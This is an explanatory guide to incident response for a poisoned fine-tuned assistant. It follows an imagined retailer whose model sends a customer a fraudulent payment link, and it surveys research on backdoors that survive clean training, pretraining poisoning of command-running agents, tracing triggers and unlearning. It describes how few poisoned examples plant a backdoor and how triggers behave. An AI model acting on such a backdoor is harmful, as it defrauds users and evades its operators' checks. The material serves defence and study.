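Once there is enough evidence of poisoning to act on, the order of the steps matters, because a careless repair can destroy evidence that investigators need. A useful starting point is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project that writes shared security guidance. Its sample plan for poisoned training data ends once a person has confirmed the poisoning, so a company has to adapt the later steps from the framework's general advice.

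### The retailer's incident

Suppose a customer complains in December that the assistant sent them to a payment page that the retailer doesn't own. The retailer has released four versions this year:

| Version | Starting model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| March | Provider's base model | Help-desk conversations |
| June | Provider's base model | Help-desk conversations |
| September | Provider's base model | Help-desk conversations and the contractor's 200 |
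| December | September version | New help-desk conversations |

The retailer should immediately redirect messages from the December version to human staff. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident, but the fraudulent link could cost another customer money at any minute. Redirecting messages first is safe as long as nobody deletes the deployment, because it doesn't change the model or its logs.

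Next, the retailer copies the evidence to storage that the people and programs under investigation can't edit. The evidence includes the dataset, its manifest, the training and audit logs, the model, and the customer's whole conversation, with the system prompt and settings. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the saved reply may be the only proof of what happened. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the retailer can't copy the weights and should ask the provider to keep them. That request would be urgent for a tuned version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will shut down in January.

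The retailer then suspends the credentials used to supply or edit the data, start the job or release the model. It should also end any open sessions, since temporary credentials can keep working after someone disables the account that issued them. The engineer who submitted the contractor's file may have known nothing about the poison, so the suspension isn't an accusation. The retailer shouldn't delete an account if that would also delete its records.

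September's version passed its tests and ran for three months, so it seems a natural replacement. Before the retailer restores it, an analyst sends the customer's message to each older version several times. If September's version also gives the fraudulent link and June's doesn't, the retailer should return to June's. June's version could still have a backdoor with another trigger, but the retailer trained it before the contractor's data arrived.

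The retailer has to search beyond the December dataset for related models. That dataset doesn't contain the contractor's file, but provenance records show that the December version started from the September version, which was trained on the file. The retailer should look up every model trained on the file, every model fine-tuned from one of those, and every dataset containing text that any of them generated. Some of the new help-desk conversations, for example, may include replies from the September assistant. The retailer should then repeat the search for models trained on datasets that contain such text.

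Finally, the retailer searches its saved replies for the fraudulent address and warns every customer who received it. It should also tell the provider and the contractor, whose other clients may have bought the same conversations. If customers' personal data has leaked, the law may require a report. The EU's data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after learning of it. CoSAI advises getting legal help because the rules differ between countries and industries.

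| Step | Record that makes it possible | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop deployment | Deployment log | Nobody knows which applications use the model |
| Preserve evidence | Saved conversations, files and logs | Investigators can't reproduce the reply |
| Suspend credentials | Audit log | The retailer has to suspend everyone or guess |
| Return to a trusted model | Test results and dataset for each version | The replacement may have the same backdoor |
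| Find related models | Provenance records | Poisoned models stay in use elsewhere |
| Notify people | Saved replies linked to customers | The retailer has to warn every customer |

A rehearsal would expose missing records before they matter. CoSAI suggests discussing an imagined attack every quarter.

### Tracing the behaviour to particular examples

Comparing the versions has already narrowed the search to what changed between June and September. To find the trigger, an investigator can remove one sentence at a time from the customer's message and send the rest to the model, repeating each test several times. If the link disappears whenever a certain phrase is missing, that phrase is probably at least part of the trigger. The investigator can then search the training data for the phrase and the fraudulent address, which may uncover the poisoned conversations in minutes.

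If the search finds nothing, influence functions and similar methods can rank the examples by how much they contributed to the bad reply. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several of these methods on a dataset the size of the retailer's, which had 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Gradient-based methods did badly because the poisoned and clean examples were very similar. RepT, which uses the model's internal representations, identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly.

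The ranking also depends on how the investigator defines the bad behaviour. In tests on Qwen3-8B, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that the best definition varied with the kind of corruption and the scoring method. The retailer could score the whole reply or only the fraudulent address. Scoring the whole reply might mostly turn up ordinary conversations about payment, so it makes sense to try both.

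Another approach is to rule out clean data in groups. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Shan and colleagues that groups training files by their estimated influence, discards the groups with no connection to the bad output, and repeats the process on the rest.

A high score doesn't prove that an example caused the behaviour, so the best way to confirm it is to retrain without the suspected examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is usually practical for a job that takes minutes or hours.

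Tracing may be impossible if investigators can't reproduce the behaviour, for instance because the trigger was in a message that nobody saved. It also fails when the poison came with the base model, since none of the retailer's 5,000 conversations caused the behaviour. Even successful tracing can miss some of the poison. Thota and Nilizadeh found only 74% of it in their hardest detection test.

### Retraining from a trusted base model

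Retraining starts again from a base model that has never seen the suspect data. It works only if enough of the poison is removed from the training data first. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, warn that any unidentified poison left in the data can reintroduce the trigger in the new model.

Suppose all 200 of the contractor's conversations are poisoned and tracing finds 74% of them. The remaining 52 could be enough for a working backdoor, since Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to plant one in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The retailer should therefore discard the contractor's whole file, even though some of the conversations may be harmless.

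### Further training on clean data

More clean training may not remove a backdoor, so a company can't rely on it to avoid starting again. The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues' date-triggered backdoors survived safety training.

More recent tests on agents had similar results. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of coding tasks cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The rate was 44% after the model also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In another version of the test, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 51% to 70%.

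Poison from pretraining can also survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data in training that included fine-tuning, training on preferred answers and reinforcement learning. The backdoor still made the agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program when a user's request contained a certain kind of ordinary-looking file path.

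The study reached the press in November 2026, when 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) reported a success rate of 92.7% for the largest model. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each request and counted a success if any contained the attacker's command, so this rate isn't the chance of an attack in a single run.

| Parameters | Success in any of 32 samples | Success in a single sample |
|---|---|---|
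| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The two measures can differ greatly. A request that produces the command 5% of the time has an 81% chance of producing it at least once in 32 samples, and so of counting as a success. The 32-sample figure matters for an attacker who gets many attempts, but the single-sample figure is a better guide to the risk each time the agent encounters the trigger.

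Clean training did not weaken the backdoor in the largest model. The any-of-32 rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Right after pretraining it averaged 30.2%, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. A base model that doesn't respond to a suspected trigger may therefore still have a backdoor. Fine-tuning a copy on trusted data and trying the trigger again would be a safer test.

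The results don't show how common such backdoors are in commercial models. The largest model was small by current standards, and a trigger made of rare symbols worked much less often, with an any-of-32 rate of 10.5%. But both triggers worked more often in larger models, and the poisoned models were about as capable as clean ones. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, since a company can't be sure its base model is clean.

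### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove what specific examples taught without retraining the whole model. Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent, which is roughly training in reverse:

θ_new = θ + α∇L

θ stands for the model's weights, ∇L is the direction in which the loss on the detected poisoned examples rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Ordinary training subtracts this term to make the example answers more likely, so adding it makes them less likely. Too much of this would damage the model, so the researchers took at most 50 steps and stopped early if the quality of its summaries fell too far.

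They tested nine models, including Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, on summarising news, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, unlearning stopped the bad behaviour on new documents in an average of 85.3% of poisoned cases (the recovery rate). Retraining without the poisoned examples reached 100%. They also report a figure of up to 96%, but it measures how far the models went back to paraphrasing documents instead of copying from them, not how much of the attack was removed.

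Unlearning was faster than retraining, but by less than the advertised factor of four to six. On average, scoring the examples took 14 minutes, after which unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. The saving was larger for big models, which took several hours to retrain but only about eight minutes to unlearn, after roughly three hours of scoring. The poison in this study had no trigger, so the results don't show whether the method can remove a backdoor.

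*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tested seven unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, on image classifiers and language models. None of the methods undid all the attacks, even when the researchers identified every poisoned example in advance.

Unlearning works better against a backdoor whose trigger is known. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in models from three families. They could remove a backdoor with twenty steps of training on ordinary text in which 1% of the examples contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same training without the trigger left the backdoors in place.

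Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others. In the same Llama model, unlearning a trigger for German also suppressed one for French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly remained when other kinds were removed. The retailer's backdoor always produces the same address, so it might be similarly hard to remove without knowing its trigger.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a way to use this effect against unknown triggers. The defender plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to displace the attacker's backdoor, and then trains the model to unlearn the harmless one. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. The method is promising, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't check whether it worked.

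### Choosing a repair

The evidence favours retraining whenever it is possible:

| Case | Best-supported repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect data came from a known source | Retrain from a trusted base model without that source | Poison in the remaining data |
| The source is unknown | Retrain on the last trusted dataset | The poison may be older than expected |
| The base model is suspect | Switch to another base model and retrain | The new one may also have a backdoor |
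| Retraining is impossible, but the trigger is known | Unlearn the trigger | Other triggers may remain |
| Retraining is impossible and there is no trigger, but the poisoned examples are known | Gradient ascent, as a temporary repair | Some of the bad behaviour may remain |

Further training on clean data isn't a reliable repair on its own in any of these cases. If the attacker is a provider's own customer, the provider has nothing to repair and should withdraw the model.

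The retailer should retrain from the provider's base model on its help-desk conversations, leaving out the contractor's file and any replies that the September or December assistant generated. It should then send the new version the customer's original message many times and run the usual release tests. If the fraudulent link appears again, the poison is either in the remaining conversations or in the base model. The retailer could then train another copy of the base model on a small set of conversations that staff have written and checked, which would help show where the poison is.
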